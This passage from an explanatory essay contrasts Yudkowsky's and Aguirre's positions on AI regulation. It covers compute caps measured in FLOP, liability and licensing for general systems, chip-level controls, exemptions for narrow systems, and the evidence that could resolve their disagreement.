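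Yudkowsky writes that restraint by the most powerful developers only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. He therefore disagrees with supporters partly about how strict the rules would have to be, as well as about whether anyone would adopt them.

### Limiting generality by law

Aguirre proposes rules that would be strictest for systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer could avoid the heaviest obligations by showing that its system lacks at least one of these. The rules would also limit computing power, which Aguirre measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

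| Measure | Proposed rule | Effect on narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers report models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or run faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Small systems are exempt |
| Cap on computing power | No model may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Little effect on systems as small as AlphaFold |
| Liability | Everyone responsible for a highly autonomous, general and capable system is liable for the harm it does, even without fault | Developers can escape this stricter liability by proving that the system is narrow |
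| Licensing | More capable systems need stronger evidence of safety, in some cases before anyone builds them | Usually lighter, but stricter for dangerous subjects such as virology |

The limits on computing power are the easiest to enforce, because only one company makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and one manufacturer produces most of the chips. Chipmakers could also build in controls, such as a whitelist of chips that each chip may connect to, or a licence that expires after a certain amount of computation.

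A fixed cap would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the requirement fell as fast for the most capable AI systems, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), and regulators would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold to keep it out of reach. Aguirre accepts that the cap would become harder to maintain and might lose its value, but he thinks the time it gained would still be worthwhile.

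To apply the exemption for narrow systems, a court or regulator would have to decide what counts as narrow. Aguirre admits that greater ability in one of his three areas tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. MAI-DxO has a narrow purpose, but the models inside it are general. If the exemption depended only on a product's purpose, companies could describe many general systems as narrow. Regulators could instead use relearning tests and transfer sets to assess what the underlying model can do or quickly learn, but few current products would then qualify for the exemption.

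Some countries might also refuse to take part. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want superintelligence. They could then make an agreement with other countries and verify that everyone keeps to it. He also supports *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that would put all development of the most advanced AI under a single international body, though he expects it to need even more political will than his own proposal.

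### Evidence that could change minds

Supporters of domain restriction need a system that is truly restricted and still good enough for people to choose it. Researchers could train two models with the same amount of computing power, one only on material for a particular job and the other on general text, and compare their work. A relearning test would show whether the narrow model lacked knowledge of other subjects. If the narrow model did the job nearly as well as the general one, banning general systems would mean giving up less than it now appears.

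Supporters also need evidence that rules can work. As a test, a cooperating company could set up a secret training run for inspectors to try to detect. Regulators would have to show that they can lower the caps as algorithms improve. The rules need not be permanent if researchers use the extra time to make general systems safe, but someone would have to estimate how long that would take.

To justify relying on one decisive system, Yudkowsky, too, would need to show that building it and using it safely is more likely to succeed than enforcing a ban. He can point to rival developers and the spread of computing power, but these show only that coordination is difficult. By his own account, the system's developers would have to succeed on their first attempt at a dangerous level of ability, but governments can repair a flawed treaty if its failure isn't catastrophic.

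Someone could refute Yudkowsky's claim about weak systems by naming a single task that a safe AI could do and that would stop others from building dangerous AI. A narrow tool might do this by making limits on computing power much easier to verify. Aguirre expects AI tools to help people govern more powerful systems, and he hopes that AI-powered proof software will help guarantee properties of programs, such as that a person can always shut them down. A verification tool would not need to overpower anyone, but it would depend on governments that want to enforce the limits, and Yudkowsky doubts that they will.
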